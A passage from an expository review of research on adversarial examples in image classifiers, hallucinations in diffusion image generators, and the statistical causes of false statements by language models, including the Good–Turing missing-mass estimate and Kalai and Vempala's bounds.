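Their best-known experiment did the opposite and kept only the fragile patterns. They started with an ordinary network trained on correctly labelled pictures. For each training picture, say of a dog, they chose another class, say "cat", altered the picture very slightly until the network labelled it "cat", and changed its label to "cat" too. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

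They chose the new class in two ways. In one version they picked it at random, so what people see in a picture had almost no connection to its label. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement, which made the visible patterns misleading. If all dogs were labeled "cat", for example, a network that relied on those patterns would call every dog in the test set a cat. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

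| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed replacement class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks could have learned to recognise cats from only the tiny alterations, so those alterations must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of cats. This is hard to reconcile with overfitting, because if the first network had relied on quirks of its own training sample, a second network that learned them would have done no better than guessing on new pictures.

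The same idea explains why attacks made for one network also fool others. Networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures and found that attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

### Objections and replies

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each independently repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment and got the same effect. The dispute that followed was about how to interpret that effect.

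The alterations may contain faint traces of ordinary, visible patterns. For example, an attack that makes a classifier mistake a dog for an aeroplane might make the picture slightly bluer, like the sky. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with ten simple features that small alterations cannot reverse. A classifier that used only these features learned enough from the random-class pictures to score 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, so visible patterns account for part of that result. When trained on the fixed-replacement pictures, it scored only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% score from the fixed-replacement pictures is therefore safer evidence of patterns people cannot see, although it is the lower of the two original results.

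*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations are not necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network trained only on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network had learned, a process called distillation.

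Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the results but argued that they support the original claim. A second network can gain from the first one's mistakes only if the patterns that caused them are useful. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn a helpful association from that error. This reply is persuasive about usefulness, but Wallace's experiments also mean that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence that the useful patterns are invisible. The claim that they are invisible depends on the alterations being small and on the fixed-replacement version, in which the visible patterns would mislead the second network.

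Nakkiran (2019) raised the most damaging objection to a general theory in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by building adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The method searches for an alteration that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the right answer. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. The same pictures fooled a newly trained network in the intended way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with these examples, the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used standard attacks.

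Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Altering the test pictures by 0.01 then changed its answer on almost all of them. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came from overfitting to wrong labels, in pictures with the same number of dimensions as those in CIFAR-10.

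Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some, not all, adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that fixing other faults will therefore not remove them all. This claim is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, but the experiments support it. Standard attacks do exploit patterns that help a network classify new photographs, though other attacks can exploit quirks that one network picked up by chance in training.

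It is less certain that people cannot see the patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the theory but still describes the patterns as noise-like and meaningless to people. But *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label that a computer would give to an adversarial image, and their guesses were well above chance for most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a reason: some fragile patterns look meaningless in isolation but are closely tied to patterns that people do recognise. If so, the two kinds of pattern are not fully separate, and a network may not be able to stop using one without losing some of the other.

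### What ten times more data would do

The theory of fragile patterns is compatible with a shortage of data. Robust training discards patterns that an attacker can reverse, which leaves less usable information in each picture, so the network needs more pictures. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard the result of Schmidt and colleagues as a natural consequence of their view. The explanations differ more clearly in their predictions about what happens when a training set grows tenfold.

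If the inevitability theorems applied to real photographs, no amount of extra data could raise robustness past a fixed limit. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, ten times as many examples let a classifier withstand alterations about three times as large, because the number of examples needed grows with the square of the alteration's size, until the alterations become comparable to the signal. That classifier is a plain average of the examples, with no adversarial training. If fragile patterns cause the errors, ordinary training should gain little from more data, because a pattern that predicts "cat" in 50,000 photographs will still predict it in 500,000. Adversarial training should gain from the extra pictures under either explanation. For a task like Nakkiran's black and white pictures, ten times as much data would also bring ten times as many wrong labels, so a network that fits them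 all could remain just as fragile.

Ordinary training is therefore the better test. In the two-spheres experiment, more data was enough to remove the quadratic network's adversarial errors, but the classes differ only in distance from the centre, so there was no fragile pattern to learn instead. Schmidt and colleagues ran experiments on digits, house numbers and small photographs. The networks trained against the largest alterations almost always had the best accuracy under attack, even on house numbers, where more than 600,000 pictures were available. Extra data has therefore not replaced adversarial training on real pictures, which favours the theory of fragile patterns over a shortage of data alone.

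More data helps adversarial training, but the early gains left a large gap between accuracy on training pictures and accuracy on new ones. In 2019, Zhai and colleagues reported that a leading method's accuracy under attack was nearly 100% on training pictures and below 60% on new ones. Extra unlabelled pictures raised the best results on CIFAR-10 that year, but those results did not show how large a training set would have to be to close the gap. The √d formula cannot give that size for photographs because it depends on a noise level that nobody has measured in them.

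## Image generators and outputs that fall between training examples

An image generator has to choose every pixel value, while a classifier only has to choose one label for a picture. The generator therefore needs data on which combinations of thousands of values make a possible picture. The number of combinations grows so fast with the dimension that no dataset could contain more than a tiny share of them, so high dimension and too little data are almost the same explanation for hallucination.

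Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to real pictures, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming, and teach a network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The prediction also gives the direction in which a noisy picture would become more probable, which is called the score:

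s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability density of the noisy picture x, and ∇ stands for the direction and steepness of the fastest increase.

The usual example of a hallucination is a sharp, realistic six-fingered hand from an image generator trained only on five-fingered hands. Nothing in the picture indicates uncertainty, so it is a confident error in the same sense as a false birthday stated without hedging.

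### Why no dataset can fill the space

Covering a line of length 1 at a spacing of 0.1 takes about 10 points. A square with sides of length 1 takes about 100, and a cube in d dimensions takes about 10^d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072. Any dataset people could collect therefore leaves almost all of the space empty, and the training data do not directly determine what a model should do in the empty regions.

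In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026, first posted in April 2025) argues from this that hallucination is inevitable in scientific uses of generative AI. There are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. No realistic dataset has enough information to show which parts of such a space hold genuine possibilities. A model that generalizes must produce outputs in regions where the data constrain it only weakly, and some of those outputs will be wrong. Rathkopf concludes that even massive increases in training data will not eliminate these errors.

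How often a model will be wrong depends on whether it has learned rules that also hold away from its training examples, so the argument alone can't predict the error rate. A model can learn some rules from a tiny fraction of the possible examples. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, trained generators on 190,000 pictures of chessboards. There are at least 10^44 valid positions, so the training set held fewer than one in 10^38 of them. Yet only 11.7% of the boards from one standard model were invalid, and some of the valid ones were new.

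Another standard model, trained on the same pictures, produced invalid boards 71% of the time. It worked directly on pixel values, while the more accurate model was a latent model, which works on a compressed version of each picture. The number of training pictures cannot explain the difference, but the lower dimension of the compressed pictures might.

### What the manifold reply changes

The standard reply to the covering argument is that real pictures lie on a data manifold, so a dataset only has to cover that manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, vary in only 26 to 43 dimensions, although each has 150,528 values. The number of examples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with this intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the number of pixels.

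Similar results now exist for diffusion models. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) finds that the intrinsic dimension and the curvature of the manifold determine how fast such a model improves with more data. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−A/(B + d))

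where n is the number of examples, d is now the intrinsic dimension, and A and B do not depend on n. The larger d is, the less each extra example helps.

The manifold reply makes the problem much smaller but does not solve it. Filling a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at a spacing of 0.1 takes 10^26 points. Standard ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs would be about 0.58 apart in such a cube, and ten times as many would still be 0.53 apart. A real manifold is not a cube, but these figures suggest that low dimension alone cannot explain why image generators work as well as they do.

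Another part of the explanation may be that pictures consist of components that combine according to rules. A network can learn what a finger looks like without seeing every possible hand. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tested this on artificial data built from several levels of rules. Its calculations of how many examples a diffusion model needs to learn each level matched the experiments. With limited data, the models followed local rules but broke global ones, and their outputs became coherent over longer distances as data and training increased. The same happened with ImageNet photographs and web text. A hand with six well-formed fingers fits this pattern because only the number of fingers is wrong. If this explanation is right, more data should reduce such errors.

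However, more data cannot fill every gap. If real pictures lie on several separate manifolds, extra examples will cover each manifold more densely, but none will fall between the manifolds. Rathkopf's second argument is that models interpolate across these gaps and so generate outputs that belong to none of the manifolds.

### Errors between clusters on a line

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that a diffusion model can generate outputs between clusters of training examples, even in one dimension. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then generated 100 million numbers. Some fell between the clusters, more than six standard deviations from any centre. The same number of draws from the true distribution would usually include none that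 far out.

Aithal and colleagues named this effect "mode interpolation" because the peaks of a distribution are called modes. It became rarer with more training examples, more generation steps and a wider gap between clusters. In a second test, with 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray points lay between nearest neighbouring clusters.

The covering argument cannot explain these errors, because 50,000 points are plenty to cover a short line. Aithal and colleagues traced them to how the network approximates the score. Halfway between two clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing towards one to pointing towards the other. The network learned a smoother version of this switch, so a sample near the midpoint may not get a strong enough push to reach either cluster. When they used the true score instead of the network, no samples ended up between clusters.

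They then tested pictures of simple shapes. Each picture had three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, and each shape appeared with a probability of one half. About 5% of the generated pictures repeated a shape, which never happened in the training data. The model had plenty of examples of what was allowed, since there were 5,000 training pictures and only eight allowed combinations, so each combination should have appeared about 625 times. In this case the interpolation took place in the network's internal representation, where pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom.

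A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. Aithal and colleagues attribute these errors to mode interpolation too, but the evidence is weaker because they argue by analogy with the repeated shapes, and nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands.

They also built a filter that uses the model's own intermediate predictions. At every step, a diffusion model's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture, and this estimate tends to fluctuate more when the result will be a hallucination. Discarding the outputs with the largest fluctuations removed 95% or 96% of hallucinations in the toy mixtures and shapes, and kept 95% to 98% of valid outputs. For hands, it removed 80% of hallucinations and kept 81% of valid outputs. About three in ten of the hands they labelled had the wrong number of fingers, so at these rates about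 one in ten of the hands that passed the filter would still be wrong.

### More data or a changed model

A score that is too smooth can come from either the data or the network. Bhosale and colleagues repeated the one-dimensional experiment and made the learned score smoother in two ways, by shrinking the training set and by penalizing large weights in the network. Both increased hallucinations. They also proved that, at a distance δ from the data, the model's probability density is at least

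C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

where C is the model's lowest density at the edge of the data, S is the largest size of the score and L is the fastest rate at which it changes. This is always above zero, so such a model can never rule out hallucinations completely. But a bell curve is also above zero everywhere, so the formula does not show that they must be common.

Their remedy adds to the training objective a term that penalizes a score for changing too slowly. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated pictures with and without this term, for models trained on the same pictures.

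| Training pictures | Pixel model | Pixel model with penalty | Latent model | Latent model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Simple shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The penalty reduced hallucinations in every case. In the pixel model, it removed more than three quarters of them for hands, cards and shapes, but only about a fifth for chessboards, where validity depends on pieces far apart on the board.

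The generation method also affects how often a model hallucinates. Two common methods, DDPM and DDIM, can use the same trained network, but only DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) proved that DDIM can leave a sample stuck near the midpoint between two clusters, while DDPM's noise helps it escape. Adding a few DDPM steps at the end of DDIM reduced hallucinations.

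Their proof assumes the exact score, which a model would learn from unlimited data, so the trap itself does not come from a shortage of data. However, they note that if the score is exact, both methods generate the same distribution of outputs. Almost no outputs in that distribution lie at the midpoint. The gap between the methods persisted when DDIM took more steps, so errors in the learned score are the most likely reason that many samples get stuck. Better data could still help by reducing those errors.

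*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference with a model trained on 5,050 photographs of hands. DDPM gave the wrong number of fingers in 10.8% of its pictures, and DDIM did so in 14.6% with 100 steps and 13.0% with 25. Some of the extra errors at 100 steps may be hands that had become clear enough to count, since the share of hands too deformed to count fell from 18.1% to 10.6% as the steps increased. Fu and colleagues then trained a model to generate each hand together with its silhouette, which cut DDIM's counting errors at 100 steps to 10.5% without any new photographs.

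Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, found that a model's possible outputs vary in more dimensions around a hallucinated hand than around a correct one. The extra dimensions allow changes that should be impossible, such as a varying number of fingers. Pushing samples towards regions with fewer dimensions during generation cut the hallucination rate for hands from 29.3% to 9.0%, with no retraining. On Stable Diffusion XL, a large general-purpose image generator, the same method cut the rate from 77.1% to 53.1% for a prompt chosen because it often produced malformed hands. They suggest that the method works less well on varied pictures because a correct hand in front of a patterned background can also have many dimensions.

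*The Physics of Data and Tasks* attributes globally incoherent pictures to limited data and training, but the network's design can also cause them. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) studied networks that, late in generation, set each pixel using a patch less than about 5 pixels across. Such a network may add a trouser leg without information about how many are already there. More training pictures would help only if they led the network to use larger patches.

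The case for more data is stronger when whole situations are missing from the training set. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) concerns models that predict how an environment will respond to an action. It identifies three types of failure and attributes all of them to a lack of training examples for some combinations of situation and action. It proposes giving each task equal weight in training and collecting new data where the model is likely to hallucinate. Targeting data collection this way is far more feasible than covering all combinations evenly.

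A model can also supply extra training data if something can check its outputs. Bhosale and colleagues started with 90,000 pictures of playing cards and a model trained with their penalty. In each round they generated 15,000 more pictures, added the valid ones to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. By the sixth round, hallucinations had fallen from 8.0% to 1.1%. This worked because a program could recognise an invalid card.

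Engineers should therefore change the model or the generation method if the training examples already show where the gaps are, and collect more data if whole situations are missing from the training data. For hands, the evidence favours changing the model. But the models trained specifically on hands used only about 5,000 to 11,000 photographs, so these experiments don't show how many errors would remain with a million.

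### When an output between examples may be a discovery

Scientists often cannot easily check whether an output is wrong. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as an output in a region where real data have almost no probability. Rathkopf objects that scientists look for structures missing from the training data, so an output between known examples could be an error or a discovery. He therefore defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents the thing under study. By this definition, a filter that removes everything unlike the training data could also discard discoveries. Artists may want outputs between known examples too. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that some interpolations combine desired attributes that never occurred together in training.

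Rathkopf's main example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but the model may give them a neat, compact one. Its developers added training examples from another model that draws these stretches as long loops. This greatly reduced the errors without eliminating them, so AlphaFold 3 also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure.

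SEEDS, a diffusion model for weather forecasting, has no such score for each forecast. Its developers cannot rule out a forecast in which the temperatures and pressures are each plausible but physically impossible together. Rathkopf argues that the results can still be reliable because meteorologists use a large set of forecasts, typically 512, and check the resulting probabilities against past weather. A few impossible forecasts have little effect on those probabilities, provided that they are not all wrong in the same direction.

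## Rare and missing facts as the cause of false statements

An image generator can fill many gaps in its training data by combining familiar parts, but a language model cannot work out a person's missing birthday that way. Measurements of accuracy first supported the claim that such gaps cause false statements, and a theorem now supports it too.

### Accuracy on rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300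 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may amount to about three statements of the fact.

Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. People who could see the background text did best on those questions, and so did language models when Kandpal and colleagues put the Wikipedia paragraph with the answer into the prompt.

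Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a standard web collection, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of them wrong.

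Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote roughly 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The best version of GPT-3 answered 35% correctly overall, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions on the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size, answered 15% of those correctly. Larger models did better mostly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that size also helped with rare facts, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on them.

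These are old models, and today's get far more questions right. But the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare knowledge despite better average performance. A controlled experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) confirms that frequency itself has an effect. The experiment trained existing models further on sentences about 100 fictional people and varied only how often each fact appeared. This changed which of two people the models later preferred as the answer to a question.

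The one contrary result comes from *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), which tested recent models, including GPT-5.2, on matching medical terms to their official codes. It found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. But it measured how common each concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. Doctors can mention a disease often without anyone writing its code next to it, so this is weak evidence against the effect of training frequency.

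### Estimating what the data lack

The Good–Turing estimate, devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, uses the facts that appear only once in a training collection to estimate how often missing facts will come up. For example, a collection might contain 10,000 mentions of birthdays, of which 2,000 are singletons, meaning that the birthday appears nowhere else in the collection. The estimate is then that about 2,000/10,000, or 20%, of future mentions will be of birthdays that the collection lacks. This share is called the missing mass.

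The estimate works because a mention removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next one to arrive. It is new to the other 9,999 only if it was a singleton, which has a 20% chance. The estimate applies to any distribution of facts, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of mentions.

The number of singletons indicates how much is missing from the training data, not whether a model gets the singletons wrong. Even if a model memorised all 2,000 of them, about 20% of future mentions would still be of birthdays it had never seen. The accuracy studies measured something different, since the facts that BLOOM got wrong were mostly rare in its training text rather than absent from it.

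### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the missing mass to derive a lower limit on hallucination. The limit applies to a base model that is trained on error-free text and generates statements without a prompt. In the birthday example, 20% of the statements in real text concern birthdays that are missing from the training data. If the model imitates real text well, about 20% of its output must also be statements that are missing from the training data. Nothing in that data shows which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

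"Imitates the text well" here means that the model is calibrated. If all possible statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, each group has the same total probability in the model's output as in real text. A model that only repeated its training text would not be calibrated, because birthdays it had seen would make up 100% of the birthday mentions in its output but only 80% of those in real text.

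Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

H ≥ S − M − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

- H is the hallucination rate, the share of generated statements that are false.
- S is the number of singletons divided by n, the number of mentions in the training text.
- M is the miscalibration, the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make it calibrated.
- e^(−s) is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones.
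- The last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose there are a million false statements for every true one, the model is perfectly calibrated and δ is 1%. With 10,000 mentions and 20% singletons, the third term is 0.0003 and the fourth is 0.06, so at least 14% of the model's statements will be false. With a million mentions and the same share of singletons, the minimum rises to 19%. For the model that only repeats its training text, M is at least 0.2, which cancels S, so the theorem is consistent with that model making no errors.

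The limit cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala described a calibrated model that memorises the facts it has seen and spreads a probability of S evenly over all other statements, so its hallucination rate is at most S. But calibration alone doesn't keep the rate that low, because a model that gives every possible statement the same probability is also calibrated.

### Judging whether a statement is valid

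The formula does not work well for birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong dates, so with δ at 1%, the third term is about 0.82 and outweighs the singleton term. Kalai and colleagues solved this in 2025 with a more general argument, which also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". They compared generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

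In the judging task, half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked evenly from all E possible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − V/E − m

Here V is the number of valid statements, and m measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text.

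The proof covers the two ways to misjudge a statement. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes generate it. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text, for example, a calibrated model gives all rejected statements, both valid ones and errors, a total probability of 20%. Very little of that can belong to valid statements, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest belongs to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the judging task.

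For a birthday that is missing from the training text, the judge can do no better than chance and gets about half the cases wrong. Doubling one half gives an error rate close to 100% on such questions. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m

N is the number of training examples, S is the share of those examples whose question is answered exactly once, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, E is 364 and the second term is only 0.005. If N is 100 million, S is 20% and calibration is perfect, a base model will get at least 18% of answers wrong. With the same S but only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the lower bound falls below zero, so the formula is informative only for large collections.

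### Whether this counts as too little data

Kalai and Vempala describe this source of hallucination as statistical and unrelated to data quality, meaning whether the training text contains false or outdated statements. Other researchers had blamed such statements for hallucination. The theorem assumes the text contains none, so cleaning up the text cannot remove the errors the theorem predicts.

But S is a property of the training data. If the data contained every fact many times, S would be close to zero and the lower limit would disappear. The theorem therefore supports the hypothesis of too little data, in the narrow sense that particular facts are missing. According to the theorem, those gaps produce false statements only if there are many plausible wrong answers and training rewards the model for matching the text.

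The benefit of more data depends on how many facts there are to learn. The table shows the expected share of mentions that are singletons in two simple cases. In the first, there are 10,000 equally common facts. In the second, there are infinitely many facts, and the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to 1/i^1.1.

| Mentions in the training text | Closed list of 10,000 facts | Endless list |
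|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 48% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 32% |

Ten times more text almost eliminates the problem for the closed list, but a hundred times more removes only a third of it for the endless list. The share may not fall at all if new text keeps bringing new facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. If half of such posts report something that nobody else mentions, half will still be singletons in a collection a thousand times larger, and about half of the lunch posts that a calibrated model generates will be made up.

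Adding training text helps with rare facts only if the text contains them. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections assembled by different groups and found that they covered nearly the same facts to nearly the same extent, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They concluded that neither five times more text nor more varied sources would help much with questions about rare facts.

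The missing mass in the theorem does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. In one case, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing legal cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a real article usually appears in many places, such as indexes, CVs and other articles' reference lists, so few titles should be singletons. They suggest that limited memory might explain why models make up new titles.

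### Changing the number of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. The facts were film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records stayed below the share of singletons, which the theorem allows because miscalibration also rose.

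They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on made-up biographies. Again, models trained on fewer singletons hallucinated less. But every training set had the same number of examples, so those with fewer singletons generally had fewer different facts to learn. A model that couldn't store all the facts could show the same trend.

Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination without adding any facts. Under the theorem, a model can hallucinate less if it is less calibrated, so they deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating some of the training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, but Miao and Kearns argue that this is not always a good idea.

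The 40% improvement applies only to statements that the model generated freely. When Miao and Kearns asked for a particular detail about a particular person, such as a birthday, repetition left the error rate about the same, while ordinary training kept lowering it slightly. Repetition made the model more likely to produce facts it had already learned well, but did not teach it the others.

The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, also responded differently. Repeating examples in the last stage increased hallucination. Repeating them in the first stage reduced it by only 8% to 10%, and repeating them in both stages made little or no difference. It is therefore hard to predict whether repetition would increase or reduce hallucination in a large modern model.

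### Hallucination and saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, miscalibration can eliminate hallucination only in a model that never produces anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements not in its training data.

Assuming the training data are true, any false statement must be new, so hallucination requires innovation, which means giving some probability to a statement outside the training data. Innovation also almost always leads to hallucination. Suppose there are at most K true statements, and U statements that the training data do not contain. If all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a K/U chance of being true. A model that gives some probability to even one of them therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1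 − K/U. This is why Das and Srivastava call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

They also proved a limit on the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

H ≥ I × (1 − K/(δU))

where I is the innovation rate. If K/U is one in a million and δ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. The formula contains no term for calibration or for the size of the training set. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which uses the same assumptions, becomes meaningless for very large collections, so it left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava showed that it cannot do so for a model that still innovates. More data could still reduce how much the model innovates, since more of what it produces would already be in the collection.

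The result is less alarming than it sounds because it follows largely from its assumptions. "True" means that the source of the training text could have produced the statement. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any statement that is not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. The result also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that almost none of them are true, which almost directly implies that new statements will nearly always be false.

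Das and Srivastava tried to relax this assumption in an experiment with 2,350 customer reviews. They trained simple models that predict each word from the previous few, then asked people and language models whether each new output could pass as a review. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But when such simple models produce something new, it is often gibberish, whereas a modern language model can write a new sentence that is true. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the relationship may not hold for modern models.

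### How arbitrary real facts are

All these results concern arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Systematic facts such as 17 < 252,395 follow a pattern, as spelling does, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about them.

Many facts are partly predictable. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often guess a person's nationality from their name, and that accuracy on questions about countries was high and did not depend on popularity. For facts like these, some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others, so the missing mass overstates how often a model has to be wrong.

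Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, took this point further. They noted that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could almost never discover anything, because almost every new statement it made would be false. In science, however, existing data make some new candidates plausible. If a fraction γ of a model's new candidates are true, it makes

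γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every false statement. At γ = 0.5, that is one discovery per falsehood, and at γ = 0.9 it is nine. With a missing mass of 20%, a calibrated model whose new statements were all of the second kind would hallucinate only about 2% of the time.

One study trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the models' knowledge cutoff. In both model families tested, models made more discoveries when their training data had more singletons, which are facts that appear only once. A training set with few singletons may therefore make a model less likely to make up facts but also less able to discover new ones.

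### Calibration and saying "I don't know"

Pretraining gives us good reason to expect base models to be calibrated, because it minimises the average penalty, −log p(x). If a model gives some group of statements too much total probability, scaling the whole group down would lower that penalty. Training should therefore remove such mismatches, as long as the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

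The evidence mostly suggests that base models are well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. Base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly. On mathematics problems, they became poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering. These tests measure whether a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala use a related but different measure, calibration over all possible statements, which they concede is too hard to compute for many models.

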